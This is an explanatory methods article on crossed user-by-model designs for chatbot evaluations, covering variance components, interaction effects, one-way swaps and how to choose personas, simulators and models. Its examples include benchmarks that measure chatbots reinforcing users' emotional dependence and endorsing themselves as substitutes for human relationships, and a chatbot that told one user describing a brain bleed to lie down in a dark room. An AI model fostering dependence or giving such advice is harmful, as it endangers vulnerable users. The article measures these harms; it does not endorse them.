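# User-by-Model Designs for Chatbot Conversations: Separating User, Model and Interaction Effects

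## What it means to divide an outcome between user and model

In a user-by-model design, the same users talk to each of several chatbots, and a judge scores every conversation. The researcher then estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between users, from differences between chatbots, and from particular pairings of the two. Psychologists have long used the same arithmetic to study pairs of people and exam scores.

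People usually divide an outcome between user and model to decide what to do about it. If a chatbot encourages a user's emotional dependence on it, for example, its operator could change the chatbot, give certain users more protection, or look for the combinations of user and chatbot that go wrong. The operator can seldom choose among these just by reading transcripts. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of people who use AI companions, describes one participant whose chatbot tended to answer with expressions of care that may have deepened the participant's reliance. Another participant felt sad to be venting to an AI because they had no one else. The chatbot seems the likelier cause in the first case and the user's circumstances in the second, but both are present in every such transcript.

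Statistics on one group of users can also link an outcome to both the user and the chatbot. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a randomized trial, participants who began more emotionally dependent on AI also ended more dependent, with a regression coefficient of 0.42. The type of chatbot participants were assigned also mattered, and the largest coefficient for a voice condition was −0.13. Comparing these coefficients does not divide the outcome between user and chatbot, because one is for a starting score and the other is for an assigned condition.

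### The outcome, the user and the model

The outcome is one number per conversation, such as a risk score, a satisfaction rating, or success or failure at a task. The *judge* who assigns it may be a person or a language model. *Model* always means the chatbot under test, and *user* means whoever writes the other side of the conversation. The user can be a human or a *simulated user*, a language model that researchers have instructed or trained to write the user's messages. A simulated user combines a *persona*, a description of a person, with a *user simulator*, the language model that plays that person.

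*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of whether chatbots reinforce a user's attachment to them, uses all of these parts. Its four personas include a 22-year-old computer-science student and a recently widowed 58-year-old retiree. A single user simulator, Claude Sonnet 4, played all four under five sets of instructions. Four sets told the simulator to escalate some form of attachment during the conversation, and the fifth was a control. The simulator talked with eight models for up to 12 exchanges per conversation. Two language-model judges then scored each of the model's replies from 0 (keeps a boundary) to 3 (actively reinforces) on seven signals, including whether the model endorses itself as a substitute for human relationships.

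A *cell* is one user paired with one model, and a *repeat* is one of several separate conversations in the same cell. If each combination of persona and instructions in CoMPASS counts as one simulated user, there are 20 users, 8 models and 160 cells. With five repeats in each cell, there are 800 conversations. The design is *crossed* because every user is paired with every model.

When a language model simulates the user, a "user effect" reflects both the persona and the simulator, unless the design varies them separately. Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, had several language models play the same personas and measured how often the user's messages treated the assistant as having a mind. Across 13 combinations of user simulator and assistant model, the choice of simulator changed both the overall rate and how strongly particular persona traits raised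 it.

Conclusions can also depend on the choice of judge. In CoMPASS (Singh et al.), the two judges' overall scores had a rank correlation of 0.80 across all conversations, but the judges led to opposite conclusions on 10 of 24 planned comparisons.

### The equation

Write y_ijk for the score of the k-th repeat between user i and model j. The two-way model of that score is

y_ijk = μ + u_i + m_j + (um)_ij + e_ijk

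The first term, μ, is the average across all users and models. The *main effect* of user i, u_i, is that user's average across all models minus μ, and the main effect of model j, m_j, is that model's average across all users minus μ. The *interaction*, (um)_ij, is what remains of the average for user i with model j after subtracting μ and both main effects. The *residual*, e_ijk, is the difference between the outcome of a single conversation and the average of its cell.

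Suppose the overall average on a risk scale from 0 to 3 is 1.2. The widowed retiree averages 1.6 across models, so his user effect is +0.4. One model averages 0.9 across users, so its model effect is −0.3. Adding both effects to the overall average gives an expected score of 1.3 for the retiree's conversations with this model. If those conversations actually average 1.9, the interaction is +0.6, which means the model is fairly safe in general but does badly with this user. One conversation between them that scores 2.1 has a residual of +0.2.

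Gill and Swartz (2001), in *Statistical analyses for round robin interaction data*, give this equation for people who meet in pairs, and they describe the interaction term as a special adjustment that one person makes for another. We can think of the term the same way here, except that either the user or the model may make the adjustment. A model may answer a lonely user differently from other users, or a user may open up more to a model with a certain manner.

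Repeated conversations in the same cell differ because language models choose their words partly at random, and in a simulation both parties do so. People also vary from day to day, and judges score inconsistently. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns against treating a single output as typical of a language model, because an analysis that omits one source of random variation attributes that variation to the other sources. With only one conversation per cell, the interaction cannot be separated from the residual.

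Medical researchers face the same difficulty when they ask whether a drug suits some patients better than others. In *The Precision HYpertenSIon Care (PHYSIC) study*, a trial of blood-pressure drugs, each patient takes all four standard drugs in turn and then takes two of them again. Without the second round, researchers couldn't tell whether a patient responded well to a drug or had lower blood pressure during that period for another reason, such as the season.

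### Variance components

For most purposes the individual effects matter less than how widely they spread. A *variance component* is the variance that one term of the equation contributes to the scores, and with random sampling of users and models the components add up:

total variance = σ²_u + σ²_m + σ²_um + σ²_e

Brennan (2003), in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*, a paper on educational measurement, explains this division with a thought experiment that also applies to chatbots. In the chatbot version, every user in the population talks to every model in existence many times. The variance of the users' average outcomes is σ²_u, the variance of the models' averages is σ²_m, and σ²_um is the variance that remains in the averages for each user-model pair after both main effects are removed. This study is impossible to run, so real studies estimate the same variances from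 a sample.

Suppose the estimates are 0.16 for users, 0.04 for models, 0.09 for the interaction and 0.11 for the residual. The total is 0.40, so users account for 40% of the variance in single conversations, models for 10%, the interaction for about 22% and the residual for the rest.

All four components measure differences, and μ is not one of them. If every model in a study encourages dependence to the same degree, the model component is zero, but it may still be right to change all the models.

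### Fixed and random factors

Users and models are the two *factors* of the design, and the particular users and models in it are the factors' *levels*. A factor is *fixed* if its levels are the only ones of interest, and *random* if they stand in for a larger population. Model is a fixed factor for a company choosing which of three models to deploy, but a random one for a researcher who uses the same models and conversations to learn how much the choice of chatbot matters in general.

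Statisticians disagree on what fixed and random effects are. Gelman (2005), in *Analysis of variance*, lists five conflicting definitions. The definition above is close to the second, under which a factor can change from fixed to random when the purpose changes, even if the data stay the same. Gelman thinks the distinction lies in how the inferences are used, not in the computation.

The same estimated components can give different reliability, depending on whether a study treats its conditions as random or fixed. Brennan illustrates this with an invented writing test in which candidates answer several essay prompts. If the prompts are a random sample, a candidate's particular skill with one of them counts as error, because another sample would have contained other prompts. If the prompts are fixed, that skill is part of what the test measures, and the reliability coefficient rises from 0.74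 to 0.88. Brennan attributes the increase to a narrower claim, since fixing the prompts gives up any conclusion about other prompts. Likewise, the results of a chatbot study with fixed models apply only to those models, not to later releases.

Researchers nearly always intend to treat users as a random factor, because they want to generalize beyond the 200 people who happened to enrol. Personas are harder to classify, since four hand-written characters are not a sample from any identifiable population. Models are also hard to classify, because studies tend to include only a few and to choose them on purpose. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), a set of memory experiments on six language models, reran its main analyses treating the six as a random sample. Differences between the models made up 36% of the variance in one outcome, but the paper notes that six models give a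 very imprecise estimate of that variance component. Treating models as random lets a study draw conclusions about models beyond those it tested, but makes those conclusions less precise.

### What each component means for action

A large model component means that some models score worse than others across the whole range of users. Replacing or retraining those models helps nearly everyone, and the operator does not need to know who the users are.

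If the user component is large, certain people have risky conversations whichever model they talk to. It then becomes worthwhile to find ways to recognise these users, limit long sessions and provide a route to human help. People plausibly carry their habits from one chatbot to the next, and *PRISM-X* (2026), an experiment with human and simulated users, concluded that user behaviour is largely a property of the person and not of the model. However, that finding concerns how people write, and someone who writes the same way to every model may still have different outcomes with each.

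Ordinary model rankings leave out the interaction. *Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 1992) roughly describes it as the extent to which the order on one side changes with the partner on the other. For chatbots, a large enough interaction means that no model is best or safest for everyone. How large it has to be depends on the gaps between the models' averages. If two models' averages differ by 0.2 points and the interaction variance is 0.09 as before (a standard deviation of 0.3), the gap between the models varies from user to user with a standard deviation of 0.3 × √2, or about 0.42. If that variation follows a normal curve, the model that is safer on average is the riskier one for about 32 users in 100. If the averages differed by a full point, the same interaction would flip the order for fewer than one user in 100.

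According to *Understanding Variation in Sets of N-of-1 Trials*, an article on experiments that compare treatments within single patients, the size of the patient-by-treatment interaction indicates whether personalised treatment is worth pursuing. Similarly, an operator considering routing different users to different models, or adapting one model to each user, should first estimate the size of the user-by-model interaction.

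### Where the method comes from

Two traditions stand behind the equation, and they differ in what they make of the interaction.

Classical test theory treats a score as a true value plus a single error term. Generalizability theory, which grew out of educational testing, splits that error into its sources, such as the choice of questions, the choice of raters, and the combinations of these with each other and with the candidates. Brennan traces its essentials to technical reports of 1960–61, which became three journal articles by Lee Cronbach, Goldine Gleser and Nageswari Rajaratnam. With Harinder Nanda, they published the defining book, *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*, in 1972. Researchers now apply the theory to language models. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) split the variance of automated evaluations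 by source and found that the choice of judge most often contributed the largest part. In this tradition, an interaction between candidates and randomly sampled questions counts as error because it makes the ranking of the candidates less reliable.

The social relations model, which Kenny and Larry La Voie developed in the late 1970s (Kenny, 2021), treats the interaction as a subject in its own right. It splits behaviour between two people into three effects, which Locke (2016), in *Social Relations Model*, illustrates with a team in which A trusts B. A may trust everybody (an *actor* effect), everybody may trust B (a *partner* effect), or A may trust B more than these two general tendencies would predict (a *relationship* effect). Back and Kenny (2010), in *The Social Relations Model*, also cite applications to dogs, mice and countries.

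In the most common version, the round robin, every member of a group meets every other member. Users talk to models but not to one another, so a user-by-model study more closely resembles the *asymmetric block* design, in which members of one category each meet members of another. *The Social-Relations Model for Asymmetric-Block-Design Data* (Kluger, Ackerman and colleagues, 2025) gives speed dating between men and women as the standard example.

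The actor is the side whose behaviour the judge scores. CoMPASS scores the model's replies, so the model is the actor and the user is the partner. Yan and colleagues' main outcome is what the user's messages imply about the assistant, so the user is the actor. The terms "user effect" and "model effect" avoid confusion, and they also suit outcomes such as task success that belong to neither side alone.

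Kenny notes that the social relations model cannot handle people who each belong to only one pair, such as married couples. The same limit applies to users who each talk to only one chatbot.

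## Why replacing one side at a time cannot isolate the interaction

When a conversation goes badly, a natural check is a *one-way swap*, which reruns the conversation with either a different model or a different user and keeps the other side the same. The resulting change in score combines the main effect of the replaced side with the interaction, so it cannot be attributed to the replaced side alone. Further swaps that keep the same side fixed will not separate the two effects.

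### Four conversations

Suppose users A and B each talk to models X and Y, and a judge scores the risk in each conversation from 0 to 100. Each score is the average of many repeats, to leave chance out of the example.

| | Model X | Model Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| User A | 10 | 12 | 11 |
| User B | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| Average | 15 | 36 | 25.5 |

When user B talks to model Y, the risk is 60 points. Replacing Y with model X lowers it to 20, a drop of 40 points, so someone who replaced only the model would attribute two-thirds of the risk to the model. Replacing B with user A lowers it to 12, a drop of 48 points, so someone who replaced only the user would attribute four-fifths of the risk to the user. The two drops add up to 88 points, which is more than the original risk of 60.

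The fourth cell, A with X, explains the excess. Moving from X to Y raises the risk by 40 points for B but by only 2 for A. The difference is the *interaction contrast*:

(60 − 20) − (12 − 10) = 38

The model swap (2 + 38) and the user swap (10 + 38) both include these 38 points. A researcher who started from A's conversations with X would miss them. Replacing the model would add 2 points of risk and replacing the user would add 10, so neither change would look alarming.

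Suppose nobody ran A with X. If user and model effects simply added up, that cell would score 12 + 20 − 60 = −28, but its true score is 10. Because a risk score can't be negative, a careful researcher would suspect an interaction, but could not measure it, because any score from 0 to 100 in the empty cell would fit the other three. Often the additive prediction is plausible, so the researcher has no such reason to suspect an interaction. If B had scored 30 with Y, for example, the prediction for A with X would have been 2.

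With all four cells, we can divide the variance among them into user, model and interaction shares. User B averages 14.5 points above the overall average and user A 14.5 below it. Model Y averages 10.5 above and model X 10.5 below. Each cell is 9.5 points above or below what these main effects predict, and that difference is the interaction. Squaring 14.5, 10.5 and 9.5 gives 210.25, 110.25 and 90.25, so the user accounts for 51% of the variance among the four cells, the model for 27% and the interaction for 22%. These shares describe only these two users and two models.

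Real conversations also involve luck, which makes swaps look more effective than they are. Researchers tend to investigate a conversation because it went badly, and part of a very bad score is usually bad luck, so the next conversation would probably score better even if neither the user nor the model were replaced. This effect is called *regression to the mean*. *Interindividual Variability in Functional Food Clinical Trials*, a review of nutrition research, lists it among the reasons why a change over time does not prove that a treatment worked. Researchers can correct for it by repeating the original pairing several times and comparing the replacement with the average of those repeats. This removes the bias from luck, but both swaps still include the 38 points.

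### Two equations with three unknowns

Adding more partners on one side does not help. If one user talks to a hundred models, that user's main effect is the same in every conversation and contributes nothing to the variance. The scores vary because the models differ in general and because this user gets on differently with each of them. The same holds with the roles reversed. Leaving out the residual, which repeats can estimate, the expected variances are:

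variance across models, with one user = σ²_m + σ²_um

variance across users, with one model = σ²_u + σ²_um

Suppose the true components are 30 for users, 50 for models and 20 for the interaction. The user swaps then show a variance of 50 and the model swaps a variance of 70. These add up to 120, although the true total is 100, because both include the interaction. A researcher who knows only the 50 and the 70 has two equations with three unknowns, and each row of this table solves them:

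| User | Model | Interaction | Interaction's share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70 | 0 | 0% |
| 30 | 50 | 20 | 20% |
| 10 | 30 | 40 | 50% |
| 0 | 20 | 50 | 71% |

Matching users to models is pointless if the top row is true, but if the bottom row is true, it matters more than either main effect, and users do not differ at all in their average risk. The two swaps establish that the interaction is at most 50. Subtracting one equation from the other cancels the interaction and shows that the model component exceeds the user component by 20. The swaps therefore show which main effect varies more, but not how much either varies.

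The equations hold only on average over all the users or models that a researcher might have held fixed. In the four-cell example, the variance between the two models is 1 for user A and 400 for user B. The average, 200.5, equals the model variance (110.25) plus the interaction variance (90.25), but neither user's value is close to it. If two teams tested the same models, one with user A and the other with user B, their results would appear to contradict each other.

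Having several partners on both sides weakens the mixture. Kenny, in *Mathematics of the SRM*, works through scores from six people who each interact with the other five. The variance of the actor effects is 1.77 for the full group, but it rises to 1.89 when he recomputes it for groups of five and to 2.11 for groups of four, because less of the relationship variance averages out with fewer partners. In a user-by-model study, the variance of users' averages over n models is σ²_u + σ²_um/n, again leaving out the residual. With the components above, that is 32 for ten models and 50 for one. A one-way swap has only one partner, so none of the interaction averages out.

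### One model per person

Many experiments with people assign each participant to a single model, for good reasons. According to *Response heterogeneity*, a paper on psychiatry and chronic pain, trials that give each patient every treatment more than once are rare because they are long and expensive, and the effects of a psychological therapy may not wear off between rounds. Conversations with chatbots can also have lasting effects.

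In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to one of four groups. Three groups judged medical scenarios with help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the control group used whatever sources they liked. Participants with a language model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, although the models working alone did so in 94.9%. The odds of naming one were 1.76 times higher in the control group. Random assignment made the groups alike on average, so the differences between them are sound estimates of each model's average effect. If half of all users resembled A and half resembled B, random assignment would likewise give average risks of 15 for X and 36 for Y, and the 21-point gap would be correct.

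Within each group, however, user effects, interactions and residuals are combined in a single spread of scores. Suppose that half the people assigned to each of two models score 10 and the other half score 50. The experiment would produce these data if everyone would have scored the same with either model, so that the choice of model affected no one's score. It would also produce them if everyone who scored 10 would have scored 50 with the other model, and vice versa, so that the choice changed everyone's score by 40 points.

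Reading transcripts does not isolate the interaction. Bean and colleagues found two participants who described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar messages. One was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. The small difference in wording may have mattered, or the advice may have varied by chance. Repeats would average out the chance variation, but the remaining difference would still combine the user effect with the user-by-model interaction.

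Measuring people beforehand does not isolate the interaction either. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, had 200 US adults write advice on a dilemma and complete a questionnaire about their values. For a second dilemma, participants either talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini or read a fixed AI-written text. Relative to the readers, all three chatbot groups shifted towards personal over social values, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale. Subtracting the earlier answers removes lasting differences in people's values, but it does not show whether someone who shifted a lot with Claude is easily swayed by any chatbot, responded to Claude in particular, or just answered the second questionnaire differently. Similar average shifts also do not mean that each participant would have shifted equally with all three chatbots.

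Counting the users whose scores crossed some threshold does not show how many of them a model "harmed". Liu, Senn and Howard (2025), in *Response to letter to the editor*, object to counting individuals this way in Alzheimer's research. They argue that when each patient in a trial receives only one treatment, researchers cannot measure how much of an individual's change the treatment caused, and that attributing differences in the proportion of "responders" to the treatment risks "causal fraud". They recommend concentrating on the average difference between groups.

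The spread of scores within each group is a partial clue to whether the effect of changing models differs between people. If scores vary much more among users of Y than among users of X, as in the four-cell example, the effect probably does differ, at least on that scale. Equal spreads are much weaker evidence that the effect is the same for everyone. *Does evidence support the high expectations placed in precision medicine?*, a review of published drug and other medical trials, found that in most of them treatment barely changed the variability of outcomes or even reduced it. It concluded that assuming one constant effect for all patients is usually reasonable. But in the example where half of each group scores 10 and half scores 50, the spreads are equal even if changing models raises half the users' scores by 40 points and lowers the other half's by 40.

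Random assignment can recover part of the interaction if researchers measure the right trait. For example, they could estimate an interaction between loneliness and model by comparing the effect of changing models among lonely and less lonely participants. How much of the full interaction this captures depends on the trait. Lakey (2016), in *Understanding the P×S Aspect of Within-Person Variation*, illustrates this with invented depression scores for four people in four situations, sorting the people into two personality types and the situations into two kinds. The types explain the whole interaction in one arrangement of the scores and none of it in another arrangement of the same scores, although the individual interactions are equally strong in both. A study that finds no interaction between loneliness and model may therefore have measured the wrong trait.

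Lakey also describes designs in which people share no partners at all, such as a study of how people react to their own parents and closest friend. In these designs, the interaction merges with the partner's main effect. The same happens with a companion chatbot that one person has customised over months, because nobody else talks to it. Merging matters little if earlier crossed studies have shown that one of the merged components is small. For how supportive people find others, a meta-analysis that Lakey cites put the interaction at 62% of the variance and the provider's main effect at 7%, so about nine-tenths of the merged amount is interaction. For leadership, the 20% for the interaction and 40% for the leader mean that only about a third is. Chatbot researchers would need a crossed study of their own outcome before assuming that either component is small.

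### When people choose their own model

Usage logs have the same gap, and people's choice of model can also distort the comparison between models. If A chooses X and B chooses Y, the log contains scores of 10 and 60, and Y looks 50 points riskier than X, more than twice the average difference of 21. If A chooses Y and B chooses X, the scores are 12 and 20, and Y looks 8 points safer, although it is riskier for both users.

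*Structured Intent as a Protocol-Like Communication Layer* (2026) includes a small study that resembles a usage log in this respect. Its 50 participants each tried three ways of writing a prompt for a task of their own, using the AI model they habitually used. Of these participants, 44% used DeepSeek, 32% used Doubao and 4% used ChatGPT. Each person's prompts can be compared with one another because the model and task stayed the same. But a difference between DeepSeek users and Doubao users could come from the models, the kinds of people who prefer them, or their tasks.

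Logs from people who use several models come closer to a crossed design, but users' choice of model still confounds the comparison. Someone may take work questions to one model and personal troubles to another, or leave a model after a bad conversation.

### A one-way design in practice

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) varied the users and kept GPT-4o as the model throughout. It used τ-bench, a benchmark in which a customer asks a customer-service model, or "agent", to change, exchange or return orders. A conversation succeeds only if the shop's database ends up exactly right and the customer has received all the information requested.

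Seshadri and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 115 retail tasks with each of four language models simulating the user. Its success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the user to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then had people attempt 18 of the tasks, chosen to range from easy to hard. GPT-4o succeeded 45.2% of the time with US participants. The rate was 50.6% with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, and this gap reached almost 19 points among participants aged 55 and over.

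On the same 18 tasks, simulated users succeeded 50.0% of the time, close to the US participants' average. But across six levels of task difficulty, the simulated and human success rates differed by an average of 15.1 percentage points. Some of that difference is probably regression to the mean, because the same five simulated runs were used to calculate the simulated rates and to set each task's difficulty level. On tasks where all five runs had failed, people succeeded 30.8% of the time.

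Each of these differences between users combines a user effect with a user-by-model interaction specific to GPT-4o. The dialect gap is a clear finding about GPT-4o, but the gap for another agent might be 2 points or 20. Replacing GPT-4o might be enough to close the gap if the gap is peculiar to that model, but will not help the people GPT-4o serves badly if most agents show a similar one.

Seshadri and colleagues kept the agent constant so that they could attribute differences to the users. They describe their core questions as independent of the agent, but the answers may still depend on it. They acknowledge that they could not assess whether the problems vary with the agent's capability, and they call for tests with weaker and stronger agents. They also suggest that evaluations may be more stable when the user simulator and agent are alike, which would be an interaction. Their agent was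 GPT-4o, and success rates varied less between runs when GPT-4o also played the user (a standard deviation of 1.2 points, against 3.3 for Claude Sonnet 3.7). With a single agent and three runs, GPT-4o might equally be a steady simulated user for any agent, or the difference might be chance.

They also read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users to decide who was at fault. They traced 62.2% of the failures with people to the user and 24.5% to the agent. This shows whose mistake caused the failure, but not whether another agent would have noticed the mistake and asked about it, which an operator choosing between agents needs to know.

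### What a one-way swap does establish

A one-way swap, with enough repeats, establishes the causal effect of that replacement for the partner that stays fixed. Moving B from Y to X lowers B's risk by 40 points, whatever the fourth cell contains, and an operator deciding only about B needs to know nothing more. Similarly, a company that is committed to one model and wants to know which users do badly with it can act on their scores without dividing them into user effect and interaction, because those users will not be talking to any other model.

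For a company that must choose one model for everybody, randomly assigning one model to each person is enough. This design estimates what Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, define as the effect of deploying one conversational system rather than another. They require the system to stay the same for all participants, a condition that fails if the developer updates it during the study or if it learns from earlier conversations. They also warn that the average effect covers very different conversations. In their example, a therapist and an internet troll both talk to a chatbot instructed to be uncivil. The therapist soon gets it to respond calmly, while the troll trades insults with it. Random assignment identifies the effect of being given that chatbot, not the effect of an uncivil conversation.

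When one side of a conversation is replaced, the other side also has to be able to respond to the replacement. An easy way to test a new model is to feed it a user's messages from an old transcript, but after the first exchange those messages respond to replies the new model never gave. A real user might have calmed down, pushed back or left. This test can compare single replies to the same conversation history, but it does not measure what would happen if the user switched models.

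One-way swaps are not enough when an operator wants to apply the result to other partners. Moving every user from Y to X because of B's result would lower A's risk by only 2 points. If X is also slower or less helpful, A would get worse service for almost no benefit.

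## Choosing the users, the models and the pairings

Researchers need a crossed study to apply a result to other conversation partners. They first have to decide which users and models to include, which of them to pair, and what to do when a conversation breaks off. Statistical analysis cannot correct most mistakes in these choices afterwards.

### What counts as the user

A simulated user has at least four parts: the persona, the user simulator, the opening request, and any instructions on how the conversation should develop, such as telling the simulator to grow steadily more attached to the chatbot. Each part can change the outcome, so each is a separate factor. Holding a part constant limits the results to that setting.

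In most tests, the choice of user simulator greatly affects the agent's measured performance. *UserProxyBench* (2026) kept the same GPT-5.5 agent and changed only the simulated user, and the agent's mean reward ranged from 0.644 to 0.796. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model on the users' side of real conversations. When this model replaced GPT-4o as the simulated user, the assistant's success rate on coding and mathematics problems fell from 74.6% to 57.4%. The effect was smaller in *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a benchmark of agents that use software tools, where one agent's main score had a standard deviation of only 2.2 points across simulators.

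To separate persona from simulator, the researcher crosses them, so that every simulator plays every persona. Ten personas and three simulators make 30 simulated users, and the user component then splits into three:

σ²_u = σ²_persona + σ²_simulator + σ²_persona×simulator

With a single simulator s, this split is impossible. Write p_i for the effect of persona i, and (ps)_is and (ms)_js for the simulator's interactions with that persona and with model j. Apart from chance, the study then estimates:

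apparent effect of persona i = p_i + (ps)_is

apparent effect of model j = m_j + (ms)_js

The simulator's main effect shifts every conversation equally, so it can't be separated from the overall average. The simulator's biases therefore look like facts about users. If it portrays lonely people as cheerful, loneliness seems harmless, and a model that happens to work well with the simulator seems good for everyone.

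The data in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) show such an interaction. Three language models played users with the same tasks, first with the generic persona "a human user" and then with a detailed persona written for the task. The detailed persona added about 100 words per conversation to the user's side with GPT-4o-mini and with Gemma 3, but 1,443 words with GPT-5.2. Researchers who used only GPT-5.2 would have concluded that a detailed persona more than triples how much a user writes. The real users wrote 150 words on average, fewer than any of these six simulated versions.

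Crossing simulators with models cannot reveal a bias that all the simulators share, so detecting one requires a study with people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulators were more uniform and more cooperative than the people, gave more information at the start, and pushed back less when things went wrong.

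The persona needs as much care as the simulator. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (2026) reports twelve simulation studies for companies. The main conclusions mostly held when some of the studies were repeated with other language models, but changing or removing persona attributes altered the outcomes. *A Three-Tier Persona Vector for Controllable User Simulation in Agentic Evaluation* (2026) divides the persona into identity, behaviour and emotional context, with 23 dimensions in all, so a researcher can vary impatience while keeping age and occupation the same.

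The opening request is easy to overlook. In CoMPASS, Singh and colleagues gave each persona its own fixed first message, so the effect of the widowed retiree persona, for example, includes the effect of opening with small talk. Yan and colleagues instead crossed their personas with 100 scenarios. Crossing requires scenarios that fit every persona, and such scenarios tend to reveal little about the user.

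Crossing every factor quickly multiplies the number of simulated users. Ten personas, three simulators, five requests and four sets of instructions make 600. Researchers usually compromise by crossing only the factors that their question is about and holding the others constant. They can also run a random selection of the combinations, as Yan and colleagues did in most of their pairings.

Human participants bring their own personality and writing style, but the researcher decides whether to assign what they ask the chatbot. Assigned requests make participants comparable. If participants choose their own topics, the conversations are more natural, but differences between topics become part of the user effect.

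### Sampling users and models

A variance component describes a population only if the sample resembles it. The researcher should therefore define the population first, for example adults who use a companion app at least weekly, and then recruit people from it or build personas from its members' survey answers.

Hand-written personas tend to differ too much from one another because their authors want clear contrasts. Suppose risk rises by 0.1 for each point on a loneliness scale from 0 to 10, and loneliness has a standard deviation of 2 in the population. Loneliness then contributes (0.1 × 2)² = 0.04 to the user variance. If half the personas score 0 and the other half score 10, the standard deviation is 5 and the contribution is 0.25, about six times the population value. Extreme personas are useful for testing whether loneliness matters at all, but not for estimating its share of the variance.

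Choosing tasks for their results causes a similar problem. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on 806 tasks in six domains in *PersonaChatBench*, with several simulated users bringing the same task. They selected their 100 programming tasks from 200 using the results of earlier runs. In 54 of these tasks, correctness had differed between a persona and a neutral user, and in the other 46, the code had been correct but had not met one of the persona's requests. They acknowledge that results on these tasks do not show how common such outcomes are.

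The population of models might be every chatbot that consumers in one country could use for free on a certain date. A researcher who cares about only three products can treat them as fixed and skip the sampling. When models are sampled, the main danger is counting near-copies as separate draws. Successive or smaller versions from one provider often share training data and methods, and in CoMPASS the differences within a provider were small compared with those between providers.

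Including several models from the same provider reduces how much a sample reveals about the average model, and a standard formula from survey sampling gives the size of the loss. If k models come from each provider and their effects have a correlation of ρ, then n models carry about as much information about the average model as n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. With two models from each of four providers and a correlation of 0.9, the eight models are equivalent to 8 / 1.9, or about 4.2, independent models. Using one model per provider avoids this loss. Using two makes sense if the researcher wants to know how much versions differ, but the analysis then needs a separate component for the provider.

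Deng and colleagues tested 20 models, including six from OpenAI and four from Anthropic. An average that weights all 20 equally gives half its weight to two companies.

The researcher also has to define each model precisely enough to run it again, including its exact version, system prompt, available tools and reasoning effort. Deng and colleagues ran most models at medium effort, DeepSeek V4.1 at low effort, and Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort in every domain except mathematics. The model effects in such a comparison include the effects of these settings.

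### Complete and partial crossing

In complete crossing, every user talks to every model. It is the better choice for simulated users, because each user's average then covers the same models and extra conversations take only computing time. Complete crossing is harder with people because they get tired. Seshadri and colleagues expected participants to need 35 to 40 minutes for four conversations. At that rate, two conversations with each of nine models would take more than two and a half hours. *PRISM-X* could cross people and models completely because it had only four models.

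With more models, each person can talk to a few of them. This plan assigns three of nine models, labelled A to I, to each of 12 people:

| People | First person | Second person | Third person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | A, B, C | D, E, F | G, H, I |
| 4–6 | A, D, G | B, E, H | C, F, I |
| 7–9 | A, E, I | B, F, G | C, D, H |
| 10–12 | A, F, H | B, D, I | C, E, G |

The plan is *balanced*, meaning that four people talk to each model and each pair of models has exactly one person in common. All comparisons between two models are therefore equally precise. A larger study can repeat the plan. With 60 people, 20 talk to each model and each pair of models has five people in common.

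Giving every model the same number of users is not enough if some groups of models share no users. Suppose a researcher used only the first row and gave A, B and C to 20 people, D, E and F to another 20, and G, H and I to the last 20. Every model would still have 20 users, but the study would be three separate experiments. If the first group's scores were 10 points higher, the cause might be the models or the people. Adding 10 to the effects of A, B and C and subtracting 10 from the effects of their users leaves every predicted score unchanged, so both explanations fit the data equally well. Random assignment would make the groups alike on average, but A and D would still have no users in common, so comparing them would be less precise than in a crossed design.

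The pairings therefore have to be *connected*. If you draw a dot for every user and every model, and a line between each user and each model they talk to, you should be able to get from any dot to any other along the lines. A long chain is enough in principle, but it gives imprecise comparisons. If one person talks to models A and B and another talks to B and D, the estimated difference between A and D is the sum of the A–B and B–D differences, each with its own error.

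Pairing users with models at random usually produces a connected design in a large study, though not an exactly balanced one. Seshadri and colleagues did something similar with tasks instead of models. Each person received four of 18 tasks at random, two from the harder levels and two from the easier ones.

Partial crossing leaves some pairings unobserved. The 12-person plan fills 36 of 108 cells, so it can't show how person 1 gets on with model D, for example. The filled cells can still show the typical size of interactions, which is often enough to answer the research question.

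### Repeats within a cell

Earlier, the widowed retiree and a fairly safe model had an expected score of 1.3 from their main effects. If their only conversation scores 1.9, the model may do badly with this user, or the conversation may have gone badly by chance. If two more conversations score 1.8 and 2.0, the pairing is probably the cause. If they score 0.8 and 1.2, the average of all three is 1.3, and there is no sign of an interaction.

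The same ambiguity affects the whole study. Without repeats, the variance left after removing the main effects estimates only the sum σ²_um + σ²_e. With repeats, the spread within cells gives a separate estimate of σ²_e. If the sum is 0.20 and σ²_e is 0.11, the interaction component σ²_um is 0.09.

A repeat is a new conversation that starts from the beginning, in which both sides can write something different. Scoring the same transcript five times measures only the judge's inconsistency. Several replies from one conversation are not repeats, because each depends on what came before. The language models should run at their normal randomness settings, since turning the randomness down makes the residual look smaller than it is in ordinary use.

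Testing many tasks partly substitutes for repeating each conversation. Deng and colleagues mostly ran one conversation for each combination of task, persona and model. DeepSeek V4.1 solved 93% of the programming tasks with one persona and 76% with another. A gap of 17 points over 100 tasks is unlikely to be pure chance, although they picked it out as the largest in its domain, and chance is more likely to have inflated a gap chosen that way. On any single task, however, a success with one persona and a failure with the other could easily be luck.

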